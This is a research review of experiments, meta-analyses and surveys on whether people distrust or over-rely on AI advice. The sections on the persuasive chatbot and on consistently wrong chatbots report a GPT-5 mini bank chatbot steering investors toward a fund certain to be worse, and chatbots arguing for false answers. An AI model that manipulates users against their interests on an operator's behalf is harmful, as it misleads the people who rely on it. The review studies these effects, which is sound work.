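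| Task | Participants | Human label | Algorithm label | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Songs' places in next week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 | About 0.76 |
| How one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| The photograph again, with students | 154 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The photograph task with students included a third group who picked their adviser before seeing any advice. Of these 52 people, 39 picked the algorithm over another participant.

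Specialists did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give 0.14 more weight to the human advice. They may have generalised too far from the 2015 studies. Logg and colleagues point out that other authors often cite those studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, although the finding was about people who had seen an algorithm err.

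Even when people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, they still gave it too little. In another experiment, 671 people learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice more, even though it influenced them more.

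The preference for algorithmic judgment was weaker when the alternative was a person's own judgment, and among national security professionals. In one experiment, 403 people chose whose forecast would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals and 301 online participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast business and political events. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and with the algorithm's advice their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

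The professionals discounted human advice as well as the algorithm's, so their behaviour was not algorithm aversion. It still made their judgments less accurate, and an organisation that saw only their rejections of the algorithm could easily mistake it for algorithm aversion.

### Why the findings differ

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm err, and their results agree with the 2015 studies, in which people who had not seen the model perform chose it at least as often as they chose the human. But people do not always accept an algorithm whose errors they have not seen. In the follow-up, participants were told the model's average error but saw none of its forecasts before choosing. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 68% chose not to use them.

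Seeing an algorithm make mistakes does not always put people off it, either. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred arguments from an "expert system" after seeing it err. LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors* summarises a 2019 survey by Nizan Packin, with 800 responses, in which people preferred algorithmic investment advisers to human brokers even after poor performance. The survey is weaker evidence than a bet because respondents had nothing at stake.

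People may also respond differently when the human adviser is a professional. Logg and colleagues took most of their human advice from anonymous participants. They cite an experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation for surgery more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi, in which participants preferred human analysts' forecasts of the S&P 500 share index to those from AI.

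Preferring a doctor or an analyst to an algorithm is not algorithm aversion if the expert is more accurate. People who follow a doctor over a computer may believe that the doctor knows more. Logg and colleagues note that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves.

Part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is confidence in oneself. The fall from 88% to 66% in Logg and colleagues' experiment came entirely from changing the human alternative, and people's confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups. In the 2015 studies, people also bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves. In Study 2, an easier target for earning the bonus made people less likely to choose the model, because it raised their confidence in their own forecasts without changing their confidence in the model. Similarly,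 Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers overrode GPT-4o too often mainly because they overrated their own information.

If self-confidence is the main obstacle to following AI advice, better AI may not remove it quickly. People would have to learn that the AI's judgment is better than theirs, and those who mostly follow their own judgment get few chances to find out. Self-confidence would hardly get in the way on tasks where people have no opinion of their own, such as questions in an unfamiliar area of law.

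Another proposal is that people accept algorithms for objective tasks and reject them for subjective ones. Logg and colleagues' results limit this proposal, because participants also favored algorithmic advice when judging the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. But the answers to both tasks did not depend on the participant's own taste, since one was a song's place in the chart and the other was someone else's opinion of a date. In earlier work that Logg and colleagues cite, people who wanted recommendations for themselves relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Friends may know their taste better, so this preference need not reflect a prejudice against machines.

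### Preferring a human adviser but following the AI

In the follow-up on adjustable forecasts, two thirds of the people who had to either hand the task to a model or do without it chose to do without it. Another group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their own forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for the first group, who forecast without seeing its output. So although most people would not hand the task to the model, seeing its forecasts brought people's own much closer to them.

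*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who made investment decisions for money. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

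On that explanation, people prefer a human because they are guessing without experience of the AI, and the preference should fade once they have used it. On the coexistence account, they would keep choosing the professional even after following ChatGPT many times. Letting the same participants choose again at the end would have been a simple test. Merkle did find that people's preference for the AI's advice weakened when they could see how their investments were doing along the way, and attributes this to outcomes distracting them from the quality of the advice. A sound investment can lose money, so people may blame an adviser for bad luck.

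In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster with Andreas Kappes, Musso (2023) compared preference and behaviour more directly. In two experiments, 138 and 578 people said which kind of adviser they preferred and then played an investment game for money. The game had 26 or 32 rounds, and in each round they chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. On average, participants leaned towards human advisers, but the weight of advice did not differ between AI and human advisers. It averaged 0.43 in the smaller experiment.

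These results fit the coexistence account, but the distrust in them was mild. The average preference in the smaller experiment was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). People who are nearly indifferent between two advisers have little reason to treat them differently. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024), an abstract on the same experiments, concludes that preference and use of advice are independent, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a strong preference for humans somewhat protects people from an AI's influence, but a weak one does not.

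Participants' stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. Someone can prefer a human to an AI and still think the AI's advice worth taking. Asking people in a survey whether they would rather have a human doctor or an AI therefore reveals little about what they will do when only the AI is available.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

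In the experiments so far, following the AI was usually right. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested what happens when it isn't in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. They recruited participants for an online experiment in April and May 2026. The final sample had 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or a bank.

Each investor decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then picked one of two providers. Both funds tracked the same fictitious index. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, the other 6 units and 3%. For an investor who puts in *x* units each period, the final value is proportional to

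(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

An investor who put in 45 units should choose the provider with the cheaper purchases, because 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 is more than 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. At 100 units, the other provider is better, with 91.2 against 89.2. The better choice changes at about 67 units, regardless of how the index performs. One fund is therefore certain to be worse, whatever the investor's attitude to risk, and anyone who finds the formula can check this with two multiplications.

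Some investors chose a provider alone. Others first exchanged messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, or with another participant who played a financial adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a provider to promote. A human adviser earned £2.50 if the investor picked that provider. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that a participant representing the bank would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice, but not which provider would trigger it.

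| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant, with the interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one. About two thirds of investors followed its bad advice and 87% followed its good advice, so they were not following it blindly. But many people who would have chosen correctly alone chose wrongly after talking to it, which is overreliance in the strict sense, at least for those who could have worked out the answer.

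Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose the better one was 0.8 percentage points higher among those who knew about the bonus. The margin of error runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but disclosure did not come close to cancelling the chatbot's influence. Greubel and colleagues cite work by Salvi and colleagues in which explicit labels on sponsored products also did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

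Investors knew from the disclosure that the bank had a conflict of interest, but not which fund earned it more, so they could not correct for the conflict without checking the fees themselves. A warning that named the fund might work better. Vague notices about conflicts of interest are common, and this experiment is a reason to doubt that they protect anyone from a persuasive chatbot.

The stakes were very low. The experiment's rules imply that the wrong choice cost an investor who put in all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and never more than about 9 pence at any level of investment. If people check advice only when checking is worth the effort, hardly anyone should have done the arithmetic. The same decision made with real savings could cost thousands of pounds, and people might then check more. But low stakes do not explain why the chatbot was more influential than a human, because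 investors with human advisers faced the same stakes.

When the adviser promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who avoided it was 13.6 percentage points lower with the bank's chatbot than with a human. The gap narrowed but did not close in a smaller test with 200 people who reported working as financial advisers. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score every conversation for persuasiveness. The chatbot scored higher, and the scores accounted for a considerable part of its advantage. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is tentative. The same model wrote the chatbot's advice and graded it, so its scores may be biased towards its own way of writing.

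GPT-5 mini recommended the worse fund even though it was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally for the better provider. A user who had tested it on such questions would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been misled once someone instructed it to sell. Even reliance that perfectly matches an AI's ability can be misplaced if the operator's aims differ from the user's. A more capable model would be better at persuading users to choose the worse fund, as well as at identifying the better one.

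Involving a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow an AI's investment advice, according to Greubel and colleagues' summary of *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues worked with a large European savings bank, whose customers received advice from AI alone or from AI together with a human adviser. The customers' greater willingness is reasonable if the adviser checks the AI's output, but if she has stopped, they are relying on a check that no longer happens.

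### Comparing experiments from different years

These experiments differ in nearly everything besides their dates, so their results may not reflect a change over time. The results do seem to follow the course that the erosion account predicts, with aversion in 2015, appreciation in 2019, and in 2026 a chatbot that led most of its users to the worse fund. But the 2015 participants bet on a formula they had seen err, while the 2026 participants talked to a fluent chatbot about a calculation they found hard. An equally persuasive chatbot might have produced the same results in 2015.

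Logg and colleagues reused the materials from the control condition of the airline studies, in which participants chose between their own forecast and a model's. The earlier participants had been roughly indifferent, while 66% of the later ones chose the model. This is a shift toward greater reliance, but the two samples were different people, tested a few years apart, and differences between the samples alone could explain it.

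Comparing different people does not show how the same people change over time. In the Auckland study, people with higher AI literacy responded more to AI forecasts. Experience may have increased their reliance, or they may have learned about AI because they already thought well of it. Logg and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about algorithms took less advice from both algorithms and people, and that older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did.

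By 2026, few participants in such an experiment are new to AI. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors, 54% of whom had already used AI for investment information. Their own participants followed the chatbot heavily within ten messages, with no wary period first, as the coexistence account predicts. But the participants could have been wary earlier, when they first tried ChatGPT at home. An experiment that begins after that point would give the same results whether or not people's distrust had worn away.

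When these experiments showed people some of the adviser's results, as in the 2015 practice rounds and Merkle's running investment results, reliance on the algorithm fell, so experience seemed to increase distrust rather than erode it. But people's reactions to 15 forecasts that are almost all visibly off are weak evidence of how they would respond to a year with an AI whose mistakes are rare and hard to spot.

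## Pooled studies and surveys on whether distrust has shrunk over the years

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it can compare early results with later ones without depending on any particular pair of experiments, though the participants at each date are different people. Repeated surveys also question different people each time, but they can show whether a population's stated trust in AI and its use of AI rise together.

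Experiments measure attitudes on different scales, so researchers first convert each result to a common unit, usually Cohen's *d*, the effect size given earlier for Logg and colleagues' experiments. The standard deviation in it measures how much individuals vary:

d = (average rating of the AI − average rating of the human) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate a human adviser 5.0 out of 7 and an AI giving the same advice 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* is −0.2, where negative values mean aversion and positive values mean appreciation. This is a small effect. If you picked at random one person who had rated the human and one who had rated the AI, the first would have given the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% if *d* were −0.5. The meta-analysis averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

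### Aversion in experiments published from 2002 to 2023

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. The average *d* was −0.21, a slight aversion to AI. Individual results ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and chance explains little of that variation. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them show appreciation of AI.

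Aversion was weaker in later publications, as Zehnle and colleagues' online results tables show:

| Published | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgments, such as of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

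Average aversion was no weaker in the late 2010s than before 2010, and nearly all of the decline came after 2019. By then, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still felt worse about it and were less inclined to choose it.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the newest publications in the dataset are from 2023, so most participants had never used a modern chatbot. Something other than chatbot use must explain most of the fall in aversion, and the dataset doesn't measure the effects of several years of using chatbots.

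Aversion also depended on the kind of AI. It was strongest for robots (−0.83, from only 13 effect sizes), compared with −0.24 for algorithms and −0.22 for AI assistants. By domain, aversion was strongest in transport (−0.80, from seven effect sizes), followed by law and public safety (−0.45) and social welfare (−0.40). In operations and management it was only −0.12. Aversion was somewhat stronger for tasks with serious consequences than for other tasks (−0.28 against −0.17), but that difference could be due to chance.

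People were much less averse to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05) than to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28). This fits the earlier finding that people accept a model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts. Aversion averaged −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and disappeared when the human was not. This helps explain why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation, since their human advisers were mostly anonymous participants.

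Some evidence suggests that people respond to how good the AI is. The average effect size, where negative values mean aversion to AI, was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better. On average, people did not clearly prefer the AI even when it performed better. Most of the effect sizes came from experiments that did not compare the AI's performance with the human's, so participants had to guess which was better.

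Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their data only weakly support this. Aversion was weaker when participants had a real stake in their answers (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers recorded actual behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23). It was slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when participants saw more than plain text (−0.26 against −0.20). All four differences could easily be due to chance, and only 21 of the 440 effect sizes came from the field. This evidence is too weak to dismiss aversion as a laboratory artefact.

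### Where aversion should last as AI improves

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and that they otherwise prefer a human. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found appreciation where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and aversion elsewhere (*d* = −0.50).

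According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and sorting large datasets but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, explains there that people see themselves as unique and doubt that an AI can grasp their situation.

To see what the rule predicts for better AI, it helps to separate the three kinds of case behind the −0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* does so in several ways. This is the version without eight outliers:

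| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |

The estimates in the table imply that if people come to see AI as more capable at an impersonal task, their aversion will turn into appreciation, a change of 0.74. For a task that seems to need personal treatment, the same shift in perceived capability would bring no improvement in attitudes. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided the tasks at the median instead.

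An average across all tasks would hide this. Suppose half of all decisions seem to need personal treatment, and people come to see AI as more capable at everything. Average aversion would fall from about −0.42 to −0.08, close to the fall Zehnle and colleagues found after 2019, although people would be as averse as ever in the decisions that seem to need personal treatment. The match may be a coincidence, but the example shows that an average near zero does not mean aversion has gone.

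The prediction is based on comparisons between different tasks, not on observing people change their minds about an AI as it improved. The figure for capable AI in personal tasks rests on only 27 effect sizes. All the studies date from 2000 to 2022, before many people had told a chatbot about their health or marriage and received an answer that fit their details. People may still want personal treatment but decide that an AI can provide it, so aversion could fade in personal tasks too.

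*Me vs. the machine?*, a newer experiment, suggests that distrust of algorithmic judgment hadn't faded. In it, 283 people said whose advice they would want on ten topics. On a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human), the average was 62.9. People leaned towards AI only on technology and software, and most strongly towards humans on dating and relationships.

The rule also does better than the proposal about objective and subjective tasks. Zehnle and colleagues found nearly the same aversion for both kinds of task, −0.19 and −0.26. When Qin and colleagues sorted tasks by how much logic or emotion they involved, the new groupings did not significantly predict appreciation.

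The two meta-analyses contradict each other on robots, however. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the strongest aversion. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports Zehnle's finding, as tourists were more averse to AI that was embodied or very human-like. Their aversion weakened or reversed in standardised hotels, as Qin's rule would predict, and in embarrassing situations, where guests may welcome an AI that doesn't judge them. Since the two large meta-analyses disagree about the direction of the effect, their averages probably depend a good deal on which experiments they included.

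### Why weaker aversion need not mean heavier reliance

The experiments changed over the years, so the fall in aversion may not mean that people have come to rely on AI more. Suppose that a tenth of the early experiments and half of the later ones involved AI with limited autonomy. With Zehnle and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of AI, average aversion would fall from −0.26 to −0.17 even if nobody's attitude had changed. These shares are hypothetical, but a real shift of that size in the mix of experiments would account for almost a third of the fall after 2019.

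Distrust could also appear to decline if more experiments showed each participant only one adviser. Both meta-analyses found more aversion when the same participants judged a human and an AI (−0.38 in Zehnle and colleagues) than when each participant judged only one (−0.19). Zehnle and colleagues mostly examined features of study design one at a time, so their tables cannot show how much of the trend would remain if all of them were held constant.

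Attitudes and behaviour may also change at different speeds. In the newest experiments, aversion had disappeared from people's judgments of competence but not from their behaviour. Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but had no significant preference when they only evaluated it. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour.

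Even the behavioural figures are only a rough guide to reliance. Of the 131 effect sizes that Zehnle and colleagues classed as behavioural responses, they classed only 67 as measures of behaviour itself, so the rest were presumably stated intentions. The one-off experiments also showed that people can choose a human adviser over an AI yet follow the AI's advice just as closely when it is on the screen.

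Even if aversion fell to zero, people would treat an AI like a human adviser, whose advice they follow only partway. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advisers in general. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Someone who moves only 37% of the way towards the advice of a far more accurate AI still relies on it too little, so the end of aversion would not be evidence of overreliance.

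Aversion can also fall without any improvement in the AI. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions had an average effect of 0.23, about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective.

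Neither approach helps people tell good advice from bad, so a company could use them to raise acceptance of a poor algorithm as easily as that of a good one. Some of the decline in aversion may have come from software makers learning to present AI more appealingly, an explanation that none of the three accounts covers.

### Surveys show use rising while stated trust falls

The best survey evidence comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, compared answers from the same 17 countries in two years:

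| Share of respondents | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Are worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Use AI at work, among employees | 54% | 67% |
| Say their organisation uses AI, among employees | 34% | 71% |

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* compares two surveys of 17 countries, one taken before the release of ChatGPT and the other between November 2024 and January 2025. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the countries, most sharply in Japan, from 43% to 21%. Use at work rose in all 17. In the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, it rose from about a third of employees to around 60%, including those who used AI only rarely.

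So trust and use moved in opposite directions over time. Yet in the second survey, employees who trusted AI more also used it more often (a correlation of 0.46). Both can be true. For example, Ana might trust AI more than Ben does and use it more. If their employer builds AI into its software, both might use it more but lose some trust after seeing it make things up. Ana could still score higher than Ben on trust and use. A correlation between people is therefore a poor guide to how trust changes as a whole population's use grows.

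Only about 3% of the employees surveyed avoided AI at work at least partly because they distrusted it. Of the 27% who never intentionally used AI at work, 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their work.

Gillespie and colleagues interpret the fall in trust as a healthy correction by people who had seen AI's errors for themselves. That would be a kind of calibration, similar to the reaction of the participants who lost confidence in a forecasting model after watching it perform. But AI got much better between the two surveys, so if trust depended on accuracy, it should have risen unless people had expected too much at first. People may also have understood the question differently, since "AI systems" might have made them think of a recommendation engine or a voice assistant in 2022 and a chatbot two years later.

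The wording also matters because trust in these surveys covers more than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues counted people as trusting AI at work if they were willing to rely on its output or share data with it. Respondents overall had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effect on society. Someone may think a chatbot's answers are excellent and still worry about where their data goes.

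The surveys and the meta-analyses point in opposite directions, which may be because they measure different things. The experiments in the meta-analyses compare an AI with a human at a specific task, and the aversion that disappeared there concerned the AI's competence. Survey respondents give their views on AI in general, without a human alternative. People can come to see AI as equal to a human expert and worry about it more for that reason.

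Later surveys show more use and continued unease. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year. According to *Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026), 48% of Americans had a positive view of AI in August 2026 and 26% had a negative one, and many used it regularly while remaining cautious about its advice. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that a Gallup study found people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. However, fearing the future is different from distrusting an AI's answer, and people who believe that AI is extremely capable may be more fearful.

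The important trend for the erosion account is how often people check AI output, and surveys provide little evidence on that. Two thirds of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' second survey said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it (42% at least sometimes and 24% rarely). Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether they used to check more. Some may also have skipped checks that weren't worth the effort, such as checking the wording of a routine email.

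The Digital News Report 2026, a Reuters Institute survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of those who use AI for news trust it, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If both percentages describe the same users, at least 52% neither say they trust AI news nor regularly open its sources. They may check in other ways or not care much whether a headline is right, but users with doubts seldom make the most obvious check, as the coexistence account predicts.

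## Experiments that follow the same people through repeated advice

The erosion account describes a change within a person, so testing it requires measuring the same people more than once. Few experiments do this, and most of those last less than an hour. They can still show how people respond as an adviser's record builds up, and whether people need to learn the right answers to judge the adviser.

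### Learning to use an algorithm

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, found a clear case of reluctance to use an algorithm fading with practice. They asked 143 students at a German university to forecast, in each of 40 rounds, whether a fictitious share's price would rise or fall. Students could make their own forecast or use an algorithm's, and earned 50 cents each time the one they used was right. They knew from the start that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Guessing was right about half the time, since earlier prices gave no clue to the next one. Students could match the algorithm by doing its arithmetic by hand, and five did.

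After each round, the students saw how the price had moved, what they had earned, and how they would have done by always using the algorithm. They chose the algorithm 25% of the time in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 46% in the five after that. The share then levelled off, averaging 51% over the last 20 rounds.

Students' underreliance shrank, but they were still far from overreliance. The algorithm was the sensible choice in every round, yet at the end they were still turning it down half the time. They had known its accuracy all along, so they only had to learn how poor their own forecasts were. Luck slows that learning, because someone who guesses has about a 24% chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm over ten rounds, and about a 4% chance over 40. That may explain why reliance rose gradually, but not why it stopped rising halfway through.

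Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022) reported a similar rise in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*. Their 474 online participants predicted which crowdfunding projects would reach their funding targets, and could hand the decision to an AI in each of seven rounds. Some groups, for example, had to pay a fee to use the AI, while others were told that other people had used it successfully. Low costs and news of other people's success encouraged people to use the AI at first. Over the rounds, use rose and the differences between groups shrank. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion seems to be temporary, though the seven rounds took only about a quarter of an hour, which is a short time to support that conclusion.

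In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They trusted and relied on a more accurate model more than a less accurate one. Their trust in the more accurate model grew over the 20 cases, and their reliance on it did not decline. Explanations that resembled a human's reasoning increased reliance only when the model was accurate.

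In the share-price and crowdfunding experiments, participants received feedback after every round. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career move may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, or never find out. If people need feedback to judge an adviser, those experiments provide little evidence about such cases.

### Chatbots that are always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback in four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing any data. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. The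 questions were hard, and students got only about half right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The share of people who switched answers in the fifth conversation shows how much influence the chatbot had after the first four.

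| Experiment | People who talked to a chatbot | Told the right answers? | Average confidence in first answer to the last question | Switched after a record of 100% right | Switched after 50% right | Switched after 0% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
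| 3 | 97 students | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

In the first two experiments, participants were unsure of the answer to the last question. Those who had received feedback were less likely to follow a chatbot with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no difference. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

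Jones and colleagues ran these two experiments at different times, so differences between the groups of students could have produced the contrast. In Experiment 3 they randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and found the same pattern. They also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and having the chatbot argue for the wrong answer whatever its record. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their right answer to a chatbot that had always been right before, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%. Students without feedback therefore gave no sign of relying less on the worse chatbot, though the gap could easily be due to chance and isn't good evidence that they preferred it.

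The 67% is worrying for a different reason, which is that these students' trust was reasonable. Their chatbot had been right four times, and had corrected them twice when they were confident and wrong. That trust made them more likely to accept its first false claim. A reviewer whose reliance matches a machine's average accuracy can be most vulnerable when a very good machine makes a rare mistake.

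Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure, either. In Experiment 1, 61% switched to the answer of a chatbot they had just seen fail four times. Weak conviction explains some of this switching, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But with only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the answer it doesn't give is correct. Participants could have used the chatbot's record of failure by keeping their original answer.

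### Judging an adviser without feedback

The design of the experiments partly explains why people could not judge the chatbot without feedback. Each participant was confident about all four of the early questions but had answered only two correctly. A good chatbot supported the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones. A bad chatbot did the reverse, so either kind agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Unless she learned the right answers, she could tell which kind she had only from the quality of its arguments.

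People were somewhat sensitive to whether the chatbot was right. Among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the chatbot in the early conversations of Experiment 3, 81% switched to its answer when it argued for the right one and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had heard four wrong arguments were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep some of their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

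The conversation itself helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made the chatbot more persuasive. Instead of talking to the chatbot, some students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line hint that named an answer. On the early questions, without feedback, they were about as likely to accept a wrong hint as a right one. On the last question, where the advice was always wrong, the hint changed 17% of answers and the conversation changed 42%.

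Outside the laboratory, people sometimes have better clues about whether an adviser is good. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people learned without any feedback which human advisers were good. People can do this by noticing whether an adviser agrees with them on things they are sure of. This works for a tax accountant asking a chatbot about tax, but it could not work here, because the researchers had balanced agreement and disagreement and because confidence was a poor guide. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The results therefore apply best to questions outside a person's expertise, which are often the ones people take to a chatbot.

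### Reliance from the first conversation to the last

If people start out distrustful and good experience wears their distrust down, few should follow the chatbot in the first conversation. In fact, most did. The table gives the share of people who adopted the chatbot's answer after first disagreeing with it:

| Experiment | Feedback | Chatbot's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
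|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 100% right | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | Yes | 50% right | 77% | 54% |
| 1 | Yes | 0% right | 56% | 35% |
| 3 | Yes | 100% right | 74% | 90% |
| 3 | Yes | 0% right | 61% | 42% |

The always-wrong chatbots started lower because they were already arguing for false answers in the first conversation. The changes in Experiment 3 could be due to chance, though they are in the same direction as those in Experiment 1. Experiment 2 showed no systematic change without feedback. In Experiment 3, the always-right chatbot's success without feedback rose from 65% to 100%, but the 100% comes from only 18 conversations, and success fell to 38% on the harder final question.

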